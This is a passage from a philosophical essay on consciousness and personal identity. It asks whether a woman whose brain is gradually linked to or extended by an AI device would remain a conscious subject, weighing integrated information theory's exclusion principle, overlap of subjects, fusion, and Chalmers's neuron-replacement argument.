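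Schwitzgebel raised a similar objection to an early version of IIT's exclusion principle. In a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, the electorate might become more integrated than any voter. At that point, a single vote would make every voter unconscious, though they would keep filling in ballots and insisting they were conscious. Elections are a weak example against the current theory, because the vote count affects voters only slowly and weakly. But his point does not depend on elections. Under exclusion, only the overlapping system with the highest φ is conscious, so a tiny change in φ can decide which system that is.

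Suppose Ruth's device is a neuromorphic chip, and the composite has slightly less φ than her cortex. While Ruth is telling a joke, an engineer replaces one unreliable circuit at the far end of the chip, which raises the composite's φ just above her cortex's. Under IIT, her cortex stops being a subject at that moment, even though no signal reaching her brain has changed yet and she finishes the joke with the same timing.

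Schwitzgebel thinks this conflicts with a principle that makes materialism attractive, that beings who are broadly alike in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious. This will not worry IIT's defenders much, since they already deny that behaviour is a reliable guide to consciousness. Blackmon's duplicates are harder for them to dismiss, because the two brains match in internal causal organisation as well as behaviour, and IIT was supposed to explain consciousness by that organisation.

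### Accepting that consciousness depends on surroundings

Mørch argues that the problem is not peculiar to IIT. Almost every theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more fundamental properties, such as physical ones.

A global workspace theorist has to accept overlapping subjects or add a rule that picks out one workspace. If the rule picks the largest, Ruth's own workspace is conscious only if it isn't attached to anything bigger. A functionalist who adds this strict maximality rule therefore has the same problem as IIT, because two identical brains could differ in whether they are conscious.

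The most direct reply is to give up the first claim. IIT's defenders can do this even though they constantly describe consciousness as intrinsic, because they use the word in another sense. *Only what exists can cause* explains that in IIT "intrinsic" means "for itself". A system could exist for itself even if its consciousness depends partly on how it compares with other systems. Mørch adds that the distances in her grid example should not bother anyone who accepts this. Nothing has to travel to the distant brains, just as a tall man entering a large hall can instantly stop you being the tallest person in it, however far away he is.

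This reply makes IIT consistent, but it doesn't make the result much easier to believe. You lose only a title when the tall man walks in, but Ruth's cortex would lose every experience it had without changing in any other way.

A rule that counted only the smallest qualifying system as conscious would avoid the problem, because whether a system contains a smaller workspace depends only on what is inside it. But Mørch points out that such a rule would stop consciousness from developing. If a young child has the smallest workspace that can support consciousness, a bigger one will form around it as her brain grows, but only the original will count, so her consciousness will stay as limited as it was. The rule would stop the composite from replacing Ruth, but it would also exclude most of Ruth's brain from the conscious system.

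Giving up the second claim is simpler, since it lets both Ruth's cortex and its copy be conscious. Blackmon recommends this, but he and Mørch note that it would not make consciousness fully intrinsic under IIT. A system's φ depends partly on the state of its background, so φ can change even if nothing inside the system does. Ruth's surroundings could still affect how conscious her cortex was. Blackmon compares φ to weight, which depends on the local gravity, and suggests researchers look for whatever corresponds to mass.

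Dropping exclusion would also make many more things conscious under IIT. Almost anything whose parts interact has some φ, so molecules, social groups and the solar system would all have experiences. Mørch thinks this should not deter someone who already accepts IIT, since the theory already implies that isolated protons are a little conscious.

### What a surviving part remembers

Blackmon also gives a positive argument for overlap, based on people who notice that part of their brain is failing. During a stroke, the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor tried to find her doctor's business card to call for help. She could still picture the card, but she could not tell the writing on the card in her hand from its background, and she was dismayed at how much she had lost. The brain tissue that noticed the loss was presumably still working, and it seemed to remember being able to read. If that tissue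 had been conscious all along, while also being part of a larger conscious region, then two conscious systems had overlapped in her head before the stroke. Blackmon makes a similar case from patients' descriptions of having one half of their brain briefly anaesthetised.

Defenders of IIT would say that the conscious system shrank. Blackmon replies that the surviving region would then have false memories of being conscious, or accurate memories of what it was like to be a different system. The shrinking would also have to be very fast, because a magnetic pulse can disable a patch of cortex for milliseconds and people can report the resulting gap in their vision. On this view, conscious systems would constantly appear and vanish.

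The argument assumes that the brain region is what remembers. But Taylor is the one who remembered being able to read, and she could be the same subject before and after the stroke even if a smaller part of her brain supported her experiences afterward. Her memory would then be accurate without any overlap between conscious systems.

The same uncertainty would arise if the engineers switched Ruth's device off after a year. She would remember the year, but that wouldn't show that she had been conscious throughout. Her memories are physical traces in her cortex, and they would be there whether the experiences had belonged to her cortex or to the composite.

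### The argument from unity

The philosopher Gregory Miller published the core of a different argument in 2018, and Mørch defends a version of it in her draft. It begins with the question of what a subject is. On one view, associated with Descartes, a subject is a thing that has experiences and is distinct from them. On the other, associated with Hume, a subject is just a bundle of unified experiences, meaning experiences that occur together from one point of view.

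Suppose Ruth sees the cup and hears the kettle, and that her device adds a constant sense of the traffic across the city. The argument uses Hume's view to show that Ruth and the composite cannot both be subjects:

1. A subject is nothing more than a set of unified experiences.
2. To make up a subject, the experiences must be unified with one another and not unified with any others.
3. Suppose the composite is a subject, and its experiences are of the cup, the kettle and the traffic.
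4. Then the experiences of the cup and the kettle are unified with the experience of the traffic.
5. Suppose Ruth is also a subject, and has those same experiences of the cup and the kettle but not the one of the traffic.
6. Then the experiences of the cup and the kettle are not unified with the experience of the traffic.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so Ruth and the composite are not both subjects.

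The case for line 1 is that when we introspect, we find experiences but never a further thing that has them. Line 2 specifies where a subject ends. Mørch argues that if the cup and kettle experiences are also unified with the traffic experience, the subject includes all three, and the first two are only part of it.

The argument doesn't depend on φ or any other physical measure, so Mørch thinks every theory of consciousness should accept its conclusion. It supports premise 2 of the worry about Ruth, but it doesn't settle which subject to give up, so premise 3 needs a further rule. If that rule selects the largest or most integrated system, the problem of the identical brains returns.

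The argument's conclusion also falls short of premise 2. It shows that two subjects can't share the very same experience, but premise 2 says they can't share the same neurons. Suppose that activity in Ruth's visual cortex supports two experiences of the cup, one belonging to her and one to the composite. Hers is unified only with her experience of the kettle, while the composite's is unified with its experiences of the kettle and the traffic. Then no experience is both unified and not unified with another, so there is no contradiction.

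To rule this out, Mørch also needs to claim that a conscious whole must have the experiences of its conscious parts. Roelofs rejects this, because a person with a sentient parasite inside her does not have the parasite's experiences. A materialist who thinks each experience is identical to a particular brain event might accept Mørch's claim, since a single event could not be two experiences. IIT's defenders have less reason to accept it. They identify an experience with the causal structure of a whole complex, and Ruth's cortex and the composite would have different structures even though they shared neurons.

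The philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile's argument against overlap, which Mørch also discusses, has the same limitation. Basile holds that how an experience feels depends on what else you are experiencing, so coffee doesn't taste exactly the same in Naples as in Edinburgh. Likewise, the cup would look slightly different to a subject that was also aware of the traffic. If an experience is nothing more than how things seem, Ruth and the composite could not share one, though each could still have its own.

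### Ways to avoid the contradiction

Anyone who accepts that Ruth and the composite share experiences can still avoid the contradiction by rejecting line 1. If subjects are distinct from their experiences, two subjects can have the same experience, much as two people can own the same house. This would also explain why Ruth had never noticed the composite, since she could know everything about her experience of the cup without knowing who else was having it.

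Mørch grants that this is coherent, but she objects that it posits a kind of thing nobody has observed. Kant thought we had to believe in such a subject to explain why our experiences are unified, but on Hume's view a relation between the experiences explains their unity. Mørch adds that even if subjects of this kind exist, we should not believe in two of them where one would do. These are reasons to prefer her view, but they don't show that overlap is impossible. Like IIT's appeal to Occam's razor, they also don't show that Ruth is the subject to remove.

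Miller himself thought his argument's conclusion could be avoided, because unity might be relative to a subject. The cup and kettle experiences could form a complete set for Ruth and an incomplete one for the composite. Mørch replies that this makes sense only if subjects are distinct from their experiences. Another suggestion is that one kind of unity holds Ruth's experiences together and another holds the composite's together. Mørch answers that we know of only one kind and can't imagine what another would be like.

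Roelofs rejects line 2. In *Combining Minds*, he defines a subject as a set of experiences that are unified with one another, whether or not they are also unified with anything else. Ruth's experiences still meet that definition inside the composite, so she is still a subject. By the same definition, any selection from a unified set of experiences is a subject. Even before Ruth had the implant, her visual experiences would have formed one subject, and her hunger together with the sound of the kettle would have formed another. Roelofs makes this easier to accept by distinguishing subjects in this minimal sense from persons, who need a coherent psychology. Ruth's share of the composite's experiences could include her memories, plans and affections, which gives her a much better claim to be a person than the combination of her hunger and the kettle's sound has.

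Mørch replies that she cannot conceive of experiences that are unified with one another and with nothing else but belong to no subject. She can easily conceive, however, that her visual experiences, which are unified with the rest of her experience, do not form a subject of their own. This counts against Roelofs's definition, on which unity alone is enough for a subject. It doesn't show that a subject can't be unified with anything outside it, because having unity only within a set of experiences could be enough for a subject without being necessary for one. Line 2 remains plausible as an account of what we ordinarily mean by a subject, but it may not apply to a case as unusual as Ruth's.

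### If minds fuse

Overlap is a pressing issue for panpsychists, who think that every physical thing is conscious, consists of conscious parts or belongs to a conscious whole. They have to explain how the very simple experiences of particles could combine into a human mind. William Seager and Mørch have both developed the *fusion view*, on which the particles' experiences blend into one new consciousness and the particles stop being conscious individually. In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Mørch contrasts this with the *phenomenal bonding view*, on which a special relation binds the particles' experiences together. Bonding leaves those experiences in place, so most versions of this view allow overlap.

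The fusion view predicts that Ruth could lose her separate consciousness. According to this view, the particles in her brain lost their own consciousness when she became conscious, and she would lose hers in the same way if the composite met the condition for fusion. Mørch suggests that this condition could be having the highest φ, and she calls IIT a kind of fusion view. The two theories conflict over the scale at which consciousness occurs, but Mørch proposes changes to IIT that would reconcile them.

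Fusion also means that consciousness can be intrinsic even if conscious systems cannot overlap, provided we give up the third claim from Mørch's 2019 paper. On this view, the physical arrangement causes the fused consciousness but does not constitute it. Something outside a system can help cause an intrinsic property, just as food can help make someone tall. Ruth's cortex and its copy would match in everything physics describes but differ in the experiences underlying the physics. Blackmon finds such answers unsatisfying because two physical duplicates would still differ in whether they were conscious.

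The view has other problems. It requires extra laws of nature to determine when minds fuse, and physicists would see no sign of these laws at work. A neurologist examining Ruth would find nothing different after the fusion. The comparison with the tallest person in the room also helps less here, because fusion happens to a brain and needs a cause. When the engineer replaced the circuit at the far end of the chip, the repair would have had to affect Ruth's cortex instantly, before any signal arrived.

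Mørch describes the fused consciousness as replacing those that formed it, which sounds like absorption. That description is natural when billions of particles with almost no experience become a person, but less so for Ruth. If the device's hardware had only the faint experiences of its particles, nearly everything in the fused consciousness would have come from her, and we could reasonably say she had grown.

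### If Ruth persists inside the composite

If conscious systems can overlap, premise 2 is false, and Ruth remains a subject for as long as her brain meets the condition for consciousness. Blackmon suggests that when overlapping subjects work together smoothly, each may receive the results of the other's thinking as ideas that simply come to it. Ruth might hum a tune and assume she had thought of it, although the composite had chosen it. Ruth and the composite would share a mouth, and both could truthfully say "I feel fine."

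The philosopher Jonathan Simon objects that if conscious systems could overlap, people with more neurons would contain more minds and so matter more morally, which he finds absurd. According to Mørch, Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that perhaps only the experiences count, so a single pain is no worse for having several subjects. On that view, a headache that Ruth and the composite shared would count once, but if each had its own headache, supported by the same neurons, there would be two pains to relieve.

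Under IIT, switching off the device could make Ruth's cortex conscious again. If conscious systems can overlap, Ruth was conscious all along, and the composite subject disappears when the device is switched off.

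## Slowly strengthening the link to a complete AI system

When the AI system is already complete and only its link to Ruth's brain grows stronger, IIT implies that strengthening the link slowly delays the moment when her brain stops being a subject but doesn't make that change any more gradual. Altman expects the merge to be gradual, and people who want to merge with AI might hope that this would make it safe even if conscious systems cannot overlap, because everyone's brain changes gradually without ending the person.

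In this scenario, the device is integrated enough to be a conscious subject before anyone connects it. Under IIT, a conventional computer could not be such a subject, so the device is a neuromorphic computer.

### φ at six strengths of coupling

Suppose the loosely joined brain from the earlier example, whose two halves form a cortex with a φ of 5, is linked to a device with a φ of 4 that connects equally to both halves. We can measure the coupling by how much the composite loses when a cut separates the device from the cortex. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is simplified in the same way as before.

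| Coupling | φ of Ruth's cortex | φ of the device | φ of the composite | Conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Ruth's cortex and the device, separately |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | Ruth's cortex and the device, separately |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Ruth's cortex and the device, separately |
| 4.9 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | Ruth's cortex and the device, separately |
| 5.1 | 5 | 4 | 5.1 | The composite |
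| 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 | The composite |

The interface is the composite's weakest point throughout, so the composite's φ equals the coupling. The φ values of the cortex and the device stay the same because nothing changes inside either one. In a living brain they would drift, but two quantities that both change smoothly can still cross at a single point. At a coupling of 4.9, the composite already has more φ than the device, but the device is still a complex. Ruth's cortex has the highest φ and excludes the composite, so the composite cannot exclude the device.

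Between 4.9 and 5.1 the composite's φ rises by only 0.2, yet the number of subjects falls from two to one. This happens after five years if the engineers raise the coupling by 1 each year, and after fifty if they work at a tenth of that speed. The cortex is never half excluded at either speed, because exclusion depends only on which φ is higher, not on the size of the difference. In one small network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, two units with a φ of 0.17 excluded the full set of three, which had a φ of 0.13, and they would have excluded it just as completely if its φ had been 0.1699.

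The calculation also leaves out history, because it uses only the current state of the units and the probabilities of what they will do next. If two patients had identical brains and links, IIT would identify the same conscious system in both, even if one link had taken ten years to build and the other an afternoon.

IIT's defenders accept that the change would be sudden. In the debate quoted by Mind Matters, Koch said that joining two brains would lead to an "abrupt transition". Tononi and Koch also argue that if the 200 million fibres between a person's two hemispheres gradually weakened, a minimal change in the signals between them would at some point cause "an all-or-none change in consciousness", and one mind would become two.

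The level of coupling at which Ruth's brain stops being a separate subject depends on the device as well as on her. To be a complex, the composite needs a higher φ than either her cortex or the device. If the device had a φ of 9 instead of 4, it would exclude the composite at every coupling up to 9, and her cortex would remain a separate subject throughout that range. So with the same link, a highly integrated device would protect her for longer than a moderately integrated one.

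A device that is already conscious does make it harder to say that Ruth has grown into the composite, because the device is a rival candidate, as Egnor was to Koch. One could answer that Ruth has the better claim because she contributes more of the composite's memories and feelings, but that reason would apply whether the engineers had worked quickly or slowly.

The table's smooth rise is a simplification. Mayeux (2026) notes in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* that integrated information "can move discontinuously under small changes in wiring". One reason is that in IIT, the weakest point is the cut with the smallest loss after dividing by the number of possible connections it crosses, but integrated information is that cut's undivided loss.

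Suppose, in a separate invented example, that the cortex and the device have 1,000 units each, and that five of the device's units are poorly attached. A one-way cut around those five crosses about 10,000 possible connections and causes a loss of 0.3. A two-way cut through the interface crosses 2 million. Once the loss at the interface rises above about 60, the cut around the five units has the smallest ratio of loss to possible connections. That cut then determines the composite's φ, which drops from 60 to 0.3.

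This would not save Ruth, because the composite without those five units has no such weak point. It would keep a φ of roughly 60 and become the rival to her cortex instead. Sudden jumps make it harder to predict when the switch will happen, but they are no reason to expect it to be gentler.

### Ties and fluctuations

The cortex and the composite are unlikely to tie exactly at any particular moment. But if the composite's φ rises continuously from 4.9 to 5.1, it must at some point equal the cortex's φ of 5. IIT would then exclude both because neither is definite, as Marshall and colleagues explain, and select the next best system without a tie.

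That system might be almost the same as one of the two that tied. Ruth's cortex minus one neuron has many of the same connections, and so does the composite minus one transistor. If either had the next highest φ, it would be the subject for as long as the tie lasted, so a tie need not leave her brain without a conscious subject. In Marshall and colleagues' ring of five units, however, removing one unit created a weak point and sharply reduced φ. If every near-duplicate of the cortex and the composite had a similar weak point, much smaller systems might be the subjects instead.

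The tie might also never occur. Tononi and Boly assume that the world consists of a finite number of units that update in discrete steps. The coupling could then go from just below 5 to just above it in a single step.

A more serious complication is that φ can fluctuate, because it depends on which units are active. Tononi and Koch say that the set of neurons in the main complex may change somewhat from moment to moment. Near the threshold, a change in Ruth's alertness could give the composite a higher φ than her cortex, leaving one subject instead of two, and another change could reverse this.

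Tononi and Koch suggest that consciousness may be a series of separate snapshots, each lasting about a tenth of a second, because exclusion seems to rule out the same neurons supporting two experiences over overlapping periods. If so, the number of subjects could change at most ten times a second. If each snapshot were as likely to belong to the cortex as to the composite, the number would change about five times a second on average.

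Strengthening the link more slowly would prolong this alternation. Suppose fluctuations raise or lower the composite's lead by up to 0.2. Ruth's cortex and the composite would alternate while the average coupling was between 4.8 and 5.2. If the coupling rose by 1 a year, the alternation would last about five months. At a tenth of that speed, it would last four years.

Some systems would not flicker. Mayeux proved that one kind of ring network has more φ in every state than any smaller set of its units. Each unit turns on when an odd number of three units, itself and its next two neighbours, are on. The ring must have at least eight units, and their number must not be a multiple of three. The whole ring always has a φ above 4, and every smaller set has less than 4. A composite with a similar guarantee would keep a higher φ than Ruth's cortex whatever she was doing. But a composite whose φ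 is rising slowly past that of her cortex starts with no lead, so some alternation seems likely unless the values jump.

### Whether anyone would notice

Ruth's behaviour wouldn't have to change at the threshold. Raising the coupling from 4.9 to 5.1 slightly alters how her neurons and the device affect each other, which could slightly alter what she does. But one φ overtaking another produces no extra signal, so it has no further effect on what she does or says.

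Ruth's experiences might change a great deal before the switch. Like Koch seeing through Egnor's eyes, she might become aware of whatever the device sent her and could describe it. If her reports grew stranger over the years, they would show that the device was affecting her cortex, but it could do that while remaining a separate subject.

The composite's experience could differ greatly from Ruth's a moment earlier, because it would have a different physical basis. To notice the difference, the composite would have to compare its experience with a memory of hers and then think that something had changed. But the circuits that make this comparison would be working almost exactly as before, so the composite would probably remember Ruth's morning as its own and carry on with her sentence. A subject that lasted for one snapshot would have no time to make the comparison.

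If IIT is correct, the engineers could cross the threshold without knowing it, because neither their instruments nor the patient's reports would reveal it.

### Whether the number of subjects must be definite

Many people will find it hard to believe that a subject could vanish because of such a small change. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that there need not always be a definite whole number of subjects. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another, and they adapt a case from Roelofs in which two conscious brains are slowly joined, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. They see four possibilities:

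1. The number of subjects stays the same throughout.
2. There are never any subjects.
3. The number changes suddenly.
4. The number changes gradually, with no sharp boundary.

They set aside the first two, which only radical panpsychists and people who deny that subjects exist would accept. They reject a sudden change because one more connection makes a tiny difference to how the brains work, while the difference between one subject and two seems huge. Someone who insists on sudden changes must also claim that no possible way of joining two subjects passes through an unclear stage. They point out that even freezing water has intermediate states when we look closely.

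Their argument is strongest against theories with imprecise conditions for consciousness. Suppose that Ruth's brain and the device each have a global workspace, and that a growing share of what enters one also reaches the modules of the other. There are plainly two workspaces at 1% and arguably only one at 99%. Global workspace theory gives no exact percentage at which the two become one, and it would be odd if such a percentage existed.

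If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, there is no point in the table at which two subjects become one. There might definitely be two subjects at a coupling of 1.5 and definitely one at 7, with a range in between where neither description is definitely true. There would then be no last moment at which Ruth was a subject, but she could still be gone by the end. The change need not resemble falling asleep, because her experience of smelling coffee could stay as vivid as ever. Only whether that experience was unified with the device's experiences would be unsettled.

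They also describe a different kind of intermediate case, which would weaken the worry about merging more. Experience A might be unified with B, and B with C, although A is not unified with C. They imagine two aliens who share a little brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and the only one they share is the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two subjects. In the opposite case, they share a million experiences, but the experiences of a green dot and a red dot are each unified with everything except each other. That seems to be one slightly disunified subject. As the brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second, and somewhere in the middle neither "one" nor "two" is clearly right.

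If Ruth and the device could share experiences in this way, we could describe the middle stage as two overlapping subjects. This would cast doubt on both premise 2 and the sharpness of the line. A vague boundary between unified and separate experiences would not by itself cast doubt on premise 2, because it could be unclear whether there were two separate subjects or one composite subject even if subjects never overlapped.

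### Why IIT keeps the sharp line

IIT's defenders reject indefinite cases because they find an indefinite experience inconceivable. The theory's mathematics also rules out such cases, since comparing values of φ always gives a whole number of complexes. For this reason, Schwitzgebel and Nelson treat IIT as an exception to their claim about theories of consciousness, but they consider the boundaries it draws implausibly sharp.

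They reply to the appeal to inconceivability that when we imagine an indefinite case, we try to bring two partly unified experiences together in our own imagination, which is fully unified. That must fail, just as we would fail to imagine one person's taste of cake and another's experience of a sonata as a single experience that neither has. A creature with a partly unified mind might imagine the case without difficulty. This seems a good reply. It doesn't show that indefinite cases are possible, but it removes the main reason for thinking they aren't.

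A better argument for a sharp line comes from *When do parts form wholes?* (McQueen and Tsuchiya, 2023), which applies IIT to the philosophical question of when several things make up a further thing. If the answer is that the parts must be close enough together, any exact distance looks arbitrary, and a vague distance leaves some objects on the border between existing and not existing. McQueen and Tsuchiya think IIT largely avoids this problem because parts make up a whole when their integrated information is at a maximum. In Ruth's case, no one has to choose 5 as the critical coupling, because that is where the composite's integrated information overtakes her cortex's.

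This explains why the line falls where it does, but not why crossing it should matter so much, which was Schwitzgebel and Nelson's complaint. The loss of a whole subject is out of proportion to a rise in φ from 4.9 to 5.1. That counts against IIT's exclusion principle, although someone with strong independent reasons to accept the theory could reasonably tolerate the disproportion.

### Other exclusion principles

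The strict maximality rule doesn't need a sharp switch. Under this rule, the composite replaces Ruth's brain as the subject as soon as it meets the condition for consciousness. If that condition is vague, it will also be vague when her brain stops being a subject. The awkward result is that her own workspace might be working perfectly, yet there could be no fact about whether it was conscious, because there was no fact about whether the composite met the condition.

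The rule could also end her separate consciousness much earlier. Suppose the condition were simply a φ of at least 1. In the table, the composite meets it by a coupling of 1.5, when Ruth's cortex still has more than three times as much φ as the composite. Under strict maximality, the composite would already have replaced her as a subject, whereas under IIT she would remain one until the coupling reached 5.

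The argument from unity doesn't require a sharp switch either. It rules out Ruth and the composite both being subjects with the same experiences, and this can be true even when it is unclear which of them exists. Similarly, it is never both day and night in one place, though at dusk it may not be clearly either. The switch has to be sharp only if any two experiences are always either definitely unified or definitely not. Schwitzgebel and Nelson observe that this follows if unity is a fundamental feature of the world and nothing fundamental is vague. So a supporter of the fusion view who takes unity to be fundamental probably needs a sudden change as much as IIT does.

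The aliens are a harder case for the argument, which defines a subject as a group of experiences unified with one another and with nothing else. If experience A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C, no group containing B meets that definition. A and B are not a subject because B is also unified with C, and the three together are not one because A and C are not unified. B would then be an experience without a subject. Defenders of the argument must either deny that such cases are possible or change their definition.

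### Staying below the threshold

Under IIT, the simplest way to avoid the switch is to stop strengthening the link while Ruth's cortex still has more φ than the composite. The engineers would have to stop well below the threshold, because a link whose average strength was just under it would sometimes exceed it. They would also have to ensure that no other overlapping system, such as the device together with her visual areas, had more φ than her cortex.

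The engineers would also have to monitor changes in her brain. Over several years, the halves of her cortex might come to communicate through the device, and the connections between them might weaken from disuse. If the φ of her cortex fell from 5 to 4.2, the threshold would fall with it, and a previously safe link with a coupling of 4.5 would make the composite the subject, even if the engineers had not changed the link. A slow merger gives her brain more time to adapt in this way, but it might equally give her brain time to strengthen its own connections, which would raise the threshold.

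Under strict maximality, the engineers would have to stop before the composite met the condition for consciousness. If the number of subjects can be indefinite, they would have to stop before that number became indefinite. Nobody can measure either limit, so the cautious choice would be a link no more integrated with the cortex than the brain's own sensory pathways. This would let Ruth use the AI without merging with it.

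## Adding or replacing small parts one at a time

If engineers add small artificial parts to Ruth's brain one at a time, she never has to merge with a complete AI system, and it is much more natural to say that she grows than that something absorbs her. If they instead replace her neurons with chips, then under IIT, enough chips of the wrong kind would end her as a subject without another subject taking her place.

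### Why each addition looks like growth

Suppose the conscious part of Ruth's cortex has 1,000 units, and its weakest point is a two-way cut between two halves of 500, which causes a loss of 5. (These numbers are also invented.) A surgeon adds one artificial unit, a tiny neuromorphic circuit that exchanges signals with both halves. By itself, the unit has at most the trace of experience that an isolated proton could have under IIT.

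Such a small part can join the conscious system because IIT divides the loss from each cut by the number of possible connections the cut crosses. The cut between the halves crosses 500,000, so its ratio is 0.00001. Cutting off the new unit crosses only 2,000, so the unit is not the weakest point if cutting it off causes a loss of more than 0.02 (or 0.01 for a cut in one direction). The weakest point is then still between the halves, and because the unit carries some signals across, the loss there rises slightly, say from 5 to 5.01. The enlarged set therefore has more φ than the old one, and the unit is part of the conscious system. If the surgeon adds 999 more units this way, half of that system will be artificial.

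IIT's exclusion principle applies in full at every step. The set of 1,001 units excludes the original 1,000, just as the composite excluded Ruth's cortex once the coupling passed 5. Strict maximality also selects the larger set, because it is larger. If a person ended whenever the old set was excluded, Ruth would not survive the addition of the first unit. Nobody would survive childhood either, because new groups of neurons join a child's conscious system as her brain develops.

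An exclusion principle compares rival systems at a single moment. To tell whether today's subject is the one who was conscious yesterday, we need an account of *persistence*, meaning what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe several. A person might be her body and brain, an immaterial soul, or a set of psychological features. On a fourth view, the self is an illusion, so Ruth has no self that could survive or be lost.

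### What would make the later subject Ruth

According to the psychological continuity view, Ruth survives if someone later inherits enough of her memories, beliefs, intentions and character. This inheritance can be indirect. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of her first day at school, but she remembers being thirty, and at thirty she remembered that day. Adding one artificial unit hardly changes what Ruth remembers or wants, so after each addition she inherits enough from the stage before. On this view, she survives all 1,000 additions, even if the final composite has few direct psychological links to the woman who had the first operation.

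Some philosophers add that a person must be able to tell a connected story of her life. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, wearable cameras whose pictures can be edited into such a story, and are unsure how they affect the wearer. A device that composes the story might weaken her by doing the interpreting for her, or help her as a diary does. The same doubt would apply to Ruth if her new units composed her story.

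Another account ties survival to continuity of experience. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) defends a strict version. If a brain's activity stops, or a completely new structure replaces the brain after consciousness has stopped, the original consciousness is irreversibly dead, even if an exact copy starts up later. Ruth passes this test if her brain keeps working during each operation, because her original tissue is still there and active. Dreamless anaesthesia is a harder case because it interrupts experience without stopping the brain. If survival required an unbroken stream of experience, anyone who has had a dreamless anaesthetic, including Ruth at her first operation, would have died.

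If consciousness comes in snapshots of about a tenth of a second, as IIT's defenders suggest, no stream of consciousness is strictly unbroken. Continuity would have to mean that each snapshot resembles the one before and develops out of it. Adding one unit in a thousand probably meets that condition. The abrupt switch to a composite containing a complete device may not, because the next snapshot comes from twice as many units.

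On a third account, a person is a living organism and survives as long as that organism stays alive. Ruth's heart, lungs and brainstem keep working through every addition, so she survives. She would also survive absorption, because linking a complete device to her cortex doesn't kill the organism. But if the conscious system were a composite that included a computer in the next room, Ruth might be alive and talking but have no experiences of her own. Small parts inside her skull avoid this problem if we count them as parts of her, as we might count an artificial hip. She would then be conscious in the way people normally are, by having a conscious system inside her head.

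### The same composite with two histories

Suppose a second woman, Nadia, starts with a brain exactly like Ruth's. Engineers assemble her 1,000 artificial units into a complete device, which runs for a month as a conscious subject but keeps no lasting memories. They then strengthen its link to her cortex until the composite has the highest φ. By coincidence, Ruth's composite and Nadia's end up with the same arrangement of units, all in the same states. IIT implies that each composite is a single conscious system and that their experiences are exactly alike.

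Ruth could still have grown while Nadia was absorbed, because what something is can depend on its history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from. Schneider also relies on history in a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. In a novel she discusses, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake still has his tumour when he climbs out of the machine, and he realises that the android is somebody else. Both have the same psychological pattern, so the pattern alone can't make someone Jake. Schneider considers also requiring a person to follow a continuous path through space and time, a requirement that only the man who left the scanner meets.

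Ruth and Nadia both meet this requirement because their brains never left their heads. But Nadia's device had been a subject in its own right, and it also followed a continuous path into the composite. Nadia therefore has a rival, unlike Ruth, just as Koch did in Egnor. This gives us some reason to say that only Ruth grew.

It would be strange for Nadia's life to depend on this. If the engineers had installed the link at full strength before they first switched the device on, the device would never have been a separate subject, and we could say that Nadia grew. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from similar puzzles that we should care about psychological continuity more than identity. By that standard, Nadia did as well as Ruth.

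The engineers could also assemble the artificial units in batches outside the skull and connect each batch when it was ready. Batches of two would be much like Ruth's additions, while a single batch of 1,000 would be Nadia's device. It is hard to believe that growth turns into absorption at some exact batch size. IIT implies a definite answer about which system is conscious after each operation, but not about the batch size at which growth would become absorption. For batches of intermediate size, "growth" and "absorption" may just be two descriptions of the same events.

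### Fast and slow mergers

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu argue that a rapid merger threatens identity more than a slow one. They deliberately leave AI aside and discuss two consenting people whose brains exchange signals directly. At the extreme, the two people blend into a "singular duo" with one set of memories, preferences and habits of thought.

They distinguish psychological *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or keeping an intention, from *continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of those links. They say a rapid merger could disrupt connectedness while continuity remained, and that this would be "a kind of death of an existing psychological identity". A slow merger might preserve connectedness, and both identities might persist.

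It isn't obvious why speed should make this difference. Suppose a couple could reach the same merged psychology in a day or over ten years. The merged mind would have the same memories and desires either way, and so the same direct links to each original person. The slow route adds strong links between each day and the next, but those links make up continuity, which Zohny and Savulescu say the rapid merger also keeps. They could reply that a rapid merger breaks continuity too, because too little connects the day before the merger with the day after.

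With that change, the claim probably extends to Ruth, since it concerns only memories and character. Her case is also easier than the couple's, because her artificial units bring no preferences for her to blend with her own. The claim is compatible with the abrupt switch in IIT, because speed could affect who the later subject is without affecting which system is conscious. The switch happens at the same coupling however slowly the engineers work.

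A slow change would also give Ruth time to stop. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that people could state in an advance directive when a merger should end, for example if it altered their core values. But someone whose values had changed might no longer want to go back.

### Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons

Suppose the surgeon replaces one of Ruth's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The surgeon repeats this until none of Ruth's neurons are left. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used a case like this to argue that consciousness would survive. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defends the principle of *organisational invariance*. Under this principle, if the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another matches that of a conscious system in enough detail,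 the two have the same kind of experiences, whatever they are made of.

His fading-qualia argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. The all-silicon version of Ruth works just as she did but experiences nothing.
2. A series of brains connects the two, each with slightly more silicon than the last.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law has a jump like that.
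5. If it fades, someone in the middle sees faint pink where Ruth saw bright red. He is perfectly rational and insists that the red is bright, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both results are implausible, so the all-silicon version probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in step 5 Joe. He admits that someone like Joe is logically possible, and claims only that his argument makes its conclusion plausible. He extends the argument to brains whose neurons are replaced by tiny people, so he would agree with Block that the colonist made of spaceships stays conscious.

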